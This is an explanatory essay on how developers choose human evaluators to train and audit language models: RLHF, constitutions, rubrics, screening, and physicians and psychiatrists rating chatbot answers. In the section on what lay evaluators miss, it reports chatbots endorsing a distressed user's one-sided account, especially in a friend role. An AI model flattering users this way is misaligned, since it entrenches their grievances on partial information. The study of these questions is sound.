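# Who should judge AI behaviour: choosing evaluators for training and auditing AI systems

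## How human judgements set AI behaviour

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a vast body of writing until it can predict what comes next. At that stage it can continue a text but has not yet learned how to respond to a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in its raw form, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

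That further training requires people to judge which answers are good, which jokes are offensive and when a request deserves a refusal. The developer then trains the model towards what those people approve. An evaluator is a person who rates, ranks or criticises AI outputs, or who proposes rules for them. Research papers also use the words annotator, rater and labeller. A feedback pool is the group of evaluators whose judgements a developer uses for one purpose. People disagree about who belongs in the pool, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how developers use people's judgements to train a model.

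### Learning from comparisons

The best-known way to shape AI behaviour with human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for language models in 2022. The developer first teaches the raw model to answer questions by showing it many well-written questions and answers. Evaluators then compare two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. If several people judge the same answers, the developer must combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts this as a separate step.

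Next the developer fits a reward model to the combined verdicts. This second model, usually adapted from the first, takes any piece of text and predicts, as a single number, how highly the evaluators would have rated it. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons themselves, but this makes little difference to the question of who should judge.

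Evaluators never see most of the answers that the reward model scores. The model bases those scores on the choices evaluators made on a limited set of prompts, and Lambert warns that biases in such data pass easily to the finished model. Most of these evaluators are professionals working through data companies. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities, and the judgements arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. One of the smaller contracts costs half a million dollars.

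Alongside RLHF, developers now put a growing share of their effort into training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and AI systems supply many of the preference judgements that people once gave. Yet Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but skewed in ways that repeat throughout the data. The rule does not cover whose preferences a human dataset records, and Lambert lists the make-up of the pool of human judges among the field's open questions.

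### Written norms and rubrics

People can also set a model's behaviour by writing down what they want. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the human contribution is a list of principles. A model drafts an answer, then repeatedly criticises it against a principle from the list and rewrites it, and the developer trains on the final versions. Then an AI grader reads pairs of answers alongside the principles and picks the better one. These choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model. *From Constitutions to Control*, a September 2026 paper, uses a fuller version of this grading stage, in which the grader reads the whole of Claude's constitution, explains in two or three sentences which of several answers fits it best, and names the winner.

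Training a model on a constitution does not require anyone to rank anything, but people still have to use their judgement when they draft it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that someone must decide who has a say in the constitution and how to reconcile what they want. OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. The post argues that this work will still be necessary with more intelligent models, because intelligence does not settle which trade-offs between values to make.

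People outside AI companies have had some say in the documents that describe how models should behave. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world for *Collective alignment* (2025). They largely agreed with its Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in some places where they did not. An earlier experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), went further and trained a model on principles gathered from the public.

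A rubric does a similar job for a single prompt. It is a list of criteria by which a grader scores any answer to that prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a constitution as the criteria that hold before anyone has seen the question, and a rubric as the criteria that apply once the question is known. They write the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

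$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

which means: check the answer against each criterion $c_k$, multiply each result by a weight $w_k$ for how much that criterion matters, and add up. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric has ten items. Five are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and so on) and five are looser principles about clarity and interest.

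AI systems write many of these rubrics, but human guidance still helps. In tests on medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that criteria written for each prompt worked better than one generic list used for all of them. It also found that rubrics predicted human preferences more accurately when they were written with access to a reference answer.

The people who write the criteria need not be experts either. For *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each person saw up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could add their own criteria. After data cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. The researchers then tested the resulting scores on new answers and found that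 they matched the group's preferences better than an individual's. When the scores favoured one answer over another, the crowd's combined ranking agreed about three-quarters of the time, while an individual evaluator agreed a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Auditing a finished model

Evaluators can also check a model after training. An audit measures how the finished model behaves but does not in itself change it. Audits use much the same methods as training. People can compare outputs, or a grader can check them against written norms. OpenAI, for example, publishes a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. Hitzig and colleagues also used their rubrics to compare models in the GPT-5 family and found differences in behaviour, but they caution that a higher score is not always better, since the criteria reflect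 the biases of the crowd that wrote them.

If the people whose judgements trained a model also audit it, they can find where the model failed to learn their judgements, but they will have difficulty finding faults in the judgements themselves.

### Four choices about the pool

Coyne identifies four points at which a developer decides what a feedback pool is: selection, instructions, validation and aggregation. The question of whether a chatbot may take a side on a contested political issue can show what is at stake at each point. For example, one *CoVal* prompt asks whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, would help the US economy.

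The developer first selects the evaluators, who could be people who have passed a test on company policy, economists, or a cross-section of adults. Economists might want the chatbot to state what the research shows, but a cross-section of adults might not trust any company's chatbot to do that.

A company's instructions to evaluators can decide how an AI should behave before the evaluators judge anything. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gave "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of the company's guidance to reviewers, and said that they should not favour any political group. The company answered reviewers' questions in weekly meetings. The policy's successor, *Intellectual freedom by design*, describes ChatGPT as objective by default, especially on contested topics. A reviewer who marked down a partisan answer under the 2023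 guidance was applying the company's view on whether chatbots should take sides, so the rating is not evidence of the reviewer's own view. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls such instructions prescriptive. Descriptive instructions leave a word like "helpful" undefined and let evaluators apply their own views of what it means.

Validation means deciding which judgements to trust. A developer can compare evaluators' answers with "gold" answers from its own staff, or compute inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often evaluators give the same judgement, usually corrected for chance. An evaluator who prefers the partisan answer has made a mistake if the instructions are prescriptive, but has expressed an opinion if they are descriptive. In the descriptive case, removing that evaluator from the pool discards an opinion the developer was trying to collect.

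The developer then has to combine the remaining judgements. Suppose six evaluators out of ten prefer a balanced answer on basic income and four prefer a verdict. A majority vote records only that the balanced answer won, while a proportional record also preserves the 60–40 split. Even if the developer chooses no rule, fitting one reward model to judgements from people with differing views still combines them, in a way that Conitzer and colleagues call opaque or flawed.

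The *CoVal* data show how condensing people's criteria into a rubric can remove a qualification. Participants proposed several criteria for the basic-income prompt. One was to let users reach their own conclusion, and another was to stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way. Both had positive average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues then used a language model and human review to produce a condensed rubric of four compatible criteria. Under this rubric, the chatbot should lay out the pros and cons and let the user decide. The rubric omits the exception for overwhelming evidence, which was in the only criterion that specified when a chatbot might take a side. The researchers acknowledge that the condensed rubrics often reflect the dominant views in their participant pool.

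### Three roles for evaluators

Coyne argues that which of these options is right depends on why the developer is asking people, and he distinguishes three reasons that developers tend to treat as one.

Evaluators may serve to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. In that case, they should answer the basic-income prompt as they think the designers would, and the designers are free to overrule answers they dislike. InstructGPT worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

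Evaluators may instead supply evidence about something the designers want to find out. It would then be irrational for the designers to ignore that evidence just because they disagree with it. The evidence can concern facts, such as what trials of basic income found, or a community's views, such as whether most people would regard a given answer as slanted. These two kinds of evidence call for different evaluators, since knowing the research on basic income does not make someone a good guide to public opinion.

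The last role is authority. The judgement of an evaluator with authority counts because of who they are, whether or not the designers find it convincing. Coyne compares a pool of such evaluators to a "mini-legislature". He thinks only a random or representative group could have this authority, and only if the developer has agreed to be bound by its judgement. One objection is that evaluators can hardly have authority over a developer that recruits them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies which then supervise them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a feedback pool relies only on the developer's word, without the statute that generally backs an agency.

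The four choices come out differently for each role, as Coyne sets them out:

| Role | Selection | Instructions | Validation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge too far | Ask what fits company policy | Designers' own answers, or agreement among evaluators | A yes or no is usually enough |
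| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Ask what is true, given what they know | Agreement among evaluators | A yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who read the community well | Ask what most people would think | Neither test fits, since disagreement is part of the finding | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative draw | Ask what the system should be allowed to do | Neither test fits, since no outside standard exists to agree on | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

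Coyne holds that extension and authority cannot be combined. A representative pool has authority only while it is independent of the designers, and everything that makes evaluators good at extension (hiring them for agreement, coaching them with worked examples, overriding them when they stray) removes that independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different standards. They are compatible when the designer only wants to get the facts right or to follow the community, since the evaluators should then track whatever the designer wants tracked.

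A judgement can serve as evidence and also carry authority. A jury's verdict binds people partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how the court picks the jurors. Coyne sees no contradiction in relying on both reasons, though he acknowledges that a representative may feel torn between seeking the truth and speaking for constituents.

Coyne assigns political controversy to authority. His example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He grants that the question has a factual answer, but he sees the decision to refuse as a matter of democratic legitimacy, on which the public should have a binding say. This is the most contestable of his assignments, because someone who puts accuracy first would treat the election as a question of fact, like the dosage of a medicine, for which Coyne wants evidence. He recommends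 separate pools of evaluators for separate qualities, so that the people who settle tone need not be the people who check medical claims. He leaves open how much weight each pool should get when they conflict.

The distinction helps in reading developers' announcements. OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, for example, gathered evidence about the public's views but gave participants no authority, and the company made the changes itself. Coyne worries that a developer might present its evaluators as independent witnesses or as authorities while still using them mainly to extend its own judgement. Some of the responsibility for harm done by the model would then seem to have passed to the evaluators, although the developer still bears most of it.

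### Diversity, representativeness and impartiality

Developers and critics also ask for pools that are diverse, representative or impartial, and often treat these as the same demand. Diversity is the range of relevant differences in a pool, whatever their proportions. Representativeness is how closely a pool matches its target population (the people whose views or interests it is meant to stand for) on stated characteristics or opinions. Impartiality means not unduly favouring any person or group, and it can apply to one evaluator, a pool or a model's outputs.

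Suppose a developer wants to know which religious jokes a chatbot may tell in a town where 90% of adults belong to one church and 10% to another. A pool of evaluators with five members of each church is diverse, but it gives the small church five times its share. A pool with nine members of the large church and one of the small church is both diverse and representative, at least on religion (it may still be unrepresentative on age or income). Suppose everyone in this second pool enjoys jokes about the other church and objects to jokes about their own. Jokes about the small church would then pass by nine votes to one, and jokes about the large church would fail by the same margin. The verdict is partial even though the pool matches the town's religious makeup. Ten members of the large church would be impartial if they held both sets of jokes to the same rule, despite having no religious diversity.

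The role a developer gives its evaluators determines which of these properties it needs. Coyne argues that complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced if the evaluators' job is to extend the designers' judgement. If they provide evidence about harm, he puts diversity first, because people outside a group may not foresee what will hurt its members. If they provide evidence about a community's views, or hold authority, he wants them to be representative.

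This leads to four positions on who should judge. Developers can screen evaluators for their ability to apply the company's own rules, turn to experts in the subject or in ethics, recruit a large, diverse group for what its members collectively notice, or let a representative sample of the public decide.

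## Evaluators chosen to apply the developer's own rules

A developer that already knows how it wants a model to behave needs evaluators who will judge as its own staff would. The obvious approach is to hire a small group, test them and stay in close touch. Their own opinions matter little, as with a newspaper's copy editors, who are expected to follow the house style whether or not they agree with it.

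### The case for a small, screened pool

The most practical argument is consistency. If half the evaluators reward a chatbot for adding a safety warning and the other half mark it down for the same warning, the reward model learns that warnings make no difference, even though every evaluator thinks they do. A small team can settle the question in a chat room the same day. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, gives ease of communication as the reason for keeping its pool of evaluators small.

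A developer can also change the instructions it gives a supervised pool. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told their evaluators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. A developer can reasonably ask contractors to make this switch, but could hardly ask it of people recruited to say what they themselves think matters.

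A developer that defers to independent experts or a sample of the public can put some of the blame on them when its model does harm. Coyne argues that a developer whose evaluators only extend its own judgement keeps all of the responsibility, and that this may be desirable, if only so that someone is answerable. Faults can also be easier to trace when evaluators apply the developer's rules. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their own instructions, which told evaluators to reward humility about what the model knew. A company can rewrite an instruction more easily than it could find and correct a habit shared by a few hundred strangers.

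Coyne also argues that developers have something like a property right. The way a company's product talks to people affects its reputation, and the company may also have an interest in free speech. He sees no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and no moral need to consult anyone else about it, though evaluators may know things about customers' tastes that designers don't. He thinks the argument is fairly strong for style and helpfulness and has a little force elsewhere. It seems weakest where an answer affects people who are neither the developer nor its customers, such as members of a religion that the chatbot jokes about.

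### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their pools in 2022

Developers were passing their own judgements to evaluators before chatbots were popular. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent the data company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. They still agreed with Scale's labellers only 38% of the time on a task about the sentiment of a text and 46% of the time on summaries. (Some comparisons in the project involved four texts, where two people guessing would agree a quarter of the time.)

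Three years later, Ouyang and colleagues used four tests to choose about 40 contractors, whom they hired through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured how closely the flags and rankings matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could recognise such speech for many groups, but said that the law did not let them hire by demographic criteria.

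The pass marks were 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers treated these as soft limits and made the final choice by their own judgement.

The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and so by proxy to OpenAI's, but they also listed other influences. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Most of the prompts came from customers, whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

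Screening did not appear to make the evaluators more alike. Screened evaluators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same vendors that took no screening test and supplied no training data. Perhaps the tests favoured people who found more to dispute in difficult answers. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did, which suggests that the researchers' preferences were not unusual. But most of the work was uncontroversial. About 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content, and about 1% asked for a moral judgement.

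Anthropic, by contrast, largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers, so they spot-checked the writing instead. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

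The researchers found that roughly 20 of their workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for piecework, had produced about 80% of the data. Even a pool that nobody has screened for agreement can therefore reflect the habits of about 20 people. They chose regular workers from this group, mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and worked with them for the rest of the project. A survey of 28 regular workers, who by then included freelancers from Upwork, found nobody aged 55 or over.

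Bai and colleagues later checked about 320 comparisons and agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of them, a rate they called poor. They had also tried having crowdworkers review each other's choices. People who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two answers in a sophisticated conversation. A 75% pass mark could therefore count against crowdworkers who have the most difficult conversations.

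Bai and colleagues used no elaborate quality control and still produced a model that their crowdworkers liked, so tight agreement may matter less than its defenders think. The evidence is partly circular, however, because both companies used their own evaluators to compare the finished models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already called this practice "perilous". Such a comparison can show that a model has learned to satisfy those evaluators, but not that they were judging the right things.

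### Written rules, AI graders and limited disclosure

By 2025 and 2026, written norms and AI graders had taken over much of this role. An AI grader given a constitution or a rubric can apply the developer's rules to far more answers than forty contractors could, and at lower cost. Coyne cites early studies in which models trained on AI rankings scored about as well on benchmarks as models trained on human rankings, or better.

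The developer chooses the grader's principles but does not fully control how it applies them. Coyne points out that when a model judges whether an answer is "harmful", it draws on how people used that word throughout its training text. Part of the principle's meaning therefore comes from other people's writing.

Outsiders can learn little about the human evaluators who remain. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six families of models from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He tried to answer ten questions about each family, including who chose the model's objectives, which objective wins in a conflict, how the company recruits and trains evaluators, whether it filters their judgements, and whether it publishes the data. The documents ranged from the InstructGPT paper to OpenAI's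 material on GPT-5 in August 2025.

All the developers built their objectives around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They often left it unclear who had chosen these objectives, and rarely explained which should take priority when they conflicted. Most described the evaluators' task, such as comparing two answers, but said far less about how they selected and trained the evaluators, or how the evaluators' backgrounds might have affected the data. Chalkidis especially criticises recent releases, in which companies do not disclose how they collected human feedback. He worries that this hides the labour of the people who gave it.

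His survey is a working paper by one researcher, and it covers what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company could train its evaluators carefully and never write about it. In 2026, after the survey, OpenAI explained who may propose changes to its Model Spec and who approves them, which partly answers the question of who decides for that company.

### What screening by agreement removes

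A pass mark can reduce a minority's share of an evaluator pool. Suppose 100 people apply to join a pool. Eighty think a chatbot may tell gentle jokes about religion, twenty think it should not, and the researchers agree with the eighty. The screening test has 20 comparisons, six of which depend on whether such jokes are acceptable. All applicants are equally careful, and each answers in line with their own view 85% of the time. To pass, an applicant must match the researchers on at least 15 of the 20 comparisons.

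An applicant from the majority will match the researchers on 85% of the test, on average, and has about a 93% chance of passing. For an applicant from the minority, a match on the jokes happens only by a slip, so the expected score is

$$\frac{14 \times 0.85 + 6 \times 0.15}{20} = 64\%$$

and the chance of passing is about 14%. Around 75 of the eighty get through, but only about three of the twenty. The minority's share of the pool falls from 20% to under 4%.

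Screening makes the pool look more reliable without making anyone in it more careful. Two people picked at random would have agreed about a pair of religious jokes 59% of the time before screening, compared with about 71% afterwards. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical study of data annotation, calls the result of such filtering "manufactured consensus". *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) warns against a similar mistake when filtering texts instead of people. Keeping only a filtered subset of its data raised the agreement score between two annotators from 0.38 to 0.49, but the paper cautions that the higher score describes the subset and does not correct the original score.

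The minority would have lost a majority vote on the jokes with or without screening. But to save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Without screening, the twenty would have decided one comparison in five if everyone did an equal share of the work. After screening, the remaining three decide fewer than one in 25, so the reward model has much less chance to learn that anyone objects.

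The test works for a developer that only wants its rule applied, but the company loses the people who could have warned it that the rule would offend a fifth of applicants. If the test had no religious jokes, though, the minority would pass as often as anyone else. Such an effect would most likely have arisen in OpenAI's test on sensitive text, which could include political material.

### Coyne's three failure modes

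Screening evaluators for agreement can also conflict with other things a developer wants from them. Coyne uses the term "self-defeat" for choices that work against each other, as when a company asks evaluators to report community standards and then drops those who disagree with its designers. He finds minor cases in both 2022 projects. Anthropic's crowdworkers discussed hard cases with the researchers on Slack, although they were supposed to use their own intuitions. OpenAI mostly wanted stand-ins for its researchers, but it also asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood.

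Coyne's version of the charge against OpenAI seems harsh, since a designer may sincerely want evaluators who notice what other groups find offensive. The flagging test is a better example, because a candidate who recognised an insult the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

Fragmentation happens when vague instructions leave each evaluator to guess whose standard to apply. The data then mixes company policy, personal opinion and guesses about what the public thinks. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The instructions for the final evaluations did define each word at length, but they also told evaluators to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invites personal preference. All 19 evaluators who answered a survey, about half the pool, agreed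 that the instructions had made their task clear, though they may still have interpreted them differently.

Coyne is especially concerned about what he calls misattribution, which is presenting evaluators as independent while using them to extend the developer's own judgement. Ouyang and colleagues largely avoid this, because they wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to a specific group of people and not to "human values" in general. Chalkidis complains that others present narrow objectives for a commercial service as universal values.

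### Rules with named authors

A developer can answer the charge of misattribution by publishing its rules and naming the people who wrote them. Anyone who objects to a rule can then quote it, ask its writers for their reasons, suggest other wording and test whether the model follows it. An anonymous crowd is much harder to argue with, even if it is perfectly representative. Ouyang and colleagues thank their evaluators by name, but a reader cannot tell who preferred which answer, or why, and the reward model combines all their choices into one score.

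This is a good argument for open rules, but Chalkidis's findings suggest that few developers can fairly make it yet. Open rules also let critics be heard without giving them any power to change the outcome. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models behave. They objected that private companies made these decisions opaquely and in ways that gave power to people with a financial interest in the result. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might collect the preference data instead. Publishing the rules would address the opacity, but people with a financial interest would still write them.

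## Experts as judges of good behaviour

Bai and colleagues wanted the people who collect preference data to have expertise as well as independence. Expertise matters regardless of who pays them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and a crowdworker rating the answer is in much the same position. If the crowdworker prefers the friendlier of two answers even though it misses a dangerous interaction, the reward model learns to score friendliness highly. A pharmacist would have caught the mistake, and adding ten more crowdworkers might not have helped.

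### What lay evaluators miss

Some harms are harder to see than a drug interaction. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked at chatbot responses to people in distress and distinguished soothing someone from endorsing their account of events. If a user writes that her sister ruined a birthday on purpose, replying "that sounds painful" soothes her, while agreeing that the sister meant it endorses her account. The chatbot has heard only one side, so its agreement could strengthen her grievance.

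The researchers collected about 9,000 answers from GPT-5.6 to posts on Reddit. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made its answers more soothing. It endorsed the user's account more often as a friend, but less often as a therapist, when it also offered more alternative readings. The researchers then showed 90 of the answers to 94 American adults, who rated the friend's and therapist's answers about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). A developer who trained a model on these ratings would have little reason to favour the therapist's answers.

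The lay evaluators also had trouble spotting endorsement when the researchers asked them to look for it. In a subset of 60 answers, two annotators with clinical training had both marked 30 instances. The lay evaluators caught 18 of these by majority vote.

Thirty instances is a small sample, and the lay evaluators did only slightly better at noticing alternative readings, catching 67%. The clinical annotators often disagreed with each other about endorsement, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.40, where 1 is perfect. Chi and colleagues also accept that endorsement can be appropriate, since some users really have suffered an injustice.

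A second argument for experts is that a developer may need fewer judgements from them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. A company that needs only a thousand examples can afford to have physicians write them. But the model may then pick up the habits of a few physicians. Anthropic's early data was similarly concentrated, with about 20 crowdworkers producing most of it.

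As models mastered the tasks that ordinary crowdworkers could check, AI companies began paying doctors, lawyers, bankers and scientists to write difficult tasks, rubrics and model answers. Mercor, a start-up that recruits these experts, announced in October 2025 that investors had valued it at $10 billion and that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

### Three kinds of expertise

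Physicians and lawyers are experts in a domain, while other people are experts in what a community thinks. A youth worker, for example, may be able to predict which jokes teenagers will find cruel without being a teenager or sharing their taste. Moral philosophers are experts in ethics, if they have any special skill at telling right from wrong. A developer can check a physician's judgments against what happens to patients and a youth worker's predictions against a survey of teenagers, but it is much harder to know how to check a philosopher's moral judgments.

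*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three communication experts, a set of crowdworkers and several AI models judged 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to help. The experts agreed with one another fairly well (a median of 0.58 after correcting for chance) and much less well with the crowd (0.33). The crowdworkers were also more generous, giving higher average ratings on 18 of 21 measures. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the helper had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding.

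These results favour the experts, but one comparison favours the crowd. In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how understood, validated or cared for they felt. On six of nine such measures, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the support-seekers were both being polite, which would make their ratings similar even if the crowd had no insight. They may be right, but whether a message made someone feel understood is a fact about that person, and a theory of good communication is only an indirect guide to it.

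### The physicians behind HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests how well AI models answer questions about health. According to the trade outlet HLTH (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who covered 26 specialties and 49 languages. The test has 5,000 simulated conversations with members of the public or clinicians. For each conversation, a physician wrote a rubric for judging the model's next message. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, each worth between -10 and 10 points, and an AI grader, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the message meets.

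Writing rubrics uses experts' time efficiently, because a physician's rubric helps to judge every model that anyone runs through the test, rather than just the two answers in a single comparison. In Fierce Healthcare's article *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, who works on a different medical test called MedHELM, said that grading each answer against physicians' criteria was a very good method.

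*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear rationale for weighting one criterion above another, and that nothing formally ties the criteria to medical evidence. It generates its own rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. Medical knowledge is also partly local. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, was a response to this problem, because HealthBench is written in English and does not cover guidelines specific to China.

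The physicians did not always agree about whether an answer met a criterion. OpenAI had 186 of them apply 34 widely used criteria to models' answers, producing 60,896 yes-or-no judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, however, so two of them guessing at that rate would split on only about 35%. Disputes were most common over whether the model had sought enough context (30.0%) and over emergency referrals (25.8%), and least common over whether it had hedged appropriately (19.2%).

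Differences in strictness between individual physicians explain little of their disagreement, accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt mattered more. Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when a separate group process had found either problem, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Physicians seem able to agree on how well an answer handles medical uncertainty, but have more trouble when the prompt leaves out basic facts such as the patient's age.

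Better prompts would therefore help, but perhaps not much, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the rest is unexplained. Some of it could be physicians giving different answers on different days, but this can't be measured because no physician judged the same case twice.

### Clinicians and ChatGPT's answers to people in distress

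In October 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence on the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom helped with this work. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the models' answers, and advised on the general approach.

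Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new version of GPT-5 with older models on more than 1,800 responses to deliberately difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o on general mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance.

The clinicians reached the same verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. As with HealthBench, how good this is depends on how often they approved. If they approved 80% of the responses, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, so 71% would be a poor result.

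OpenAI's headline figure, a 65% to 80% drop in responses that fell short, is the company's estimate of how much less often the model departed from detailed guides. OpenAI wrote those guides, and outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. The figure did not come from the clinicians' ratings, and it uses a different baseline, an August version of GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o. The clinicians' ratings are evidence that professionals found the answers better, while the larger figure mainly shows that the model had learned to follow OpenAI's guides. In Coyne's terms, the project used clinicians both as a source of evidence and to help extend the company's own judgement.

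### When experts disagree

Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts share a standard. Three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together practising on examples and discussing their differences. They then rated 360 answers that four AI models had written to invented messages about mental health, using eight five-point scales that included correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm.

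The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers rather than differences between raters or error. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the scale, and anything under 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. Answers about suicidal thoughts were among the most disputed, with scores differing from the group's average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The gap is modest, but a developer would hope for closer agreement on answers about suicidal thoughts.

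Interviews with the psychiatrists suggest why they differed. The first considered mainly whether an answer could hurt someone, and tended to pass those that could not. The second worried about answers so cold that the person "closes the chat and doesn't try again". The third stressed how little a chatbot knows about a user's culture and circumstances, and wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2 for how well they handled the chatbot's limits. The first was content if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the first gives such an answer a 4 and the third gives it a 2, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's judgement.

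Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common these views are in the profession. A developer could also settle this particular disagreement with one line in the instructions on whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. The scores would then be much closer, but that would not show what helps patients.

Something like this may explain why other clinicians have agreed much more. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five dimensions of safety, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. They judged how a chatbot recognises and responds to the risk of suicide, which is a narrower matter than the psychiatrists judged. The result shows that clinicians can agree about suicide, but it doesn't show whether they would have chosen the same five dimensions.

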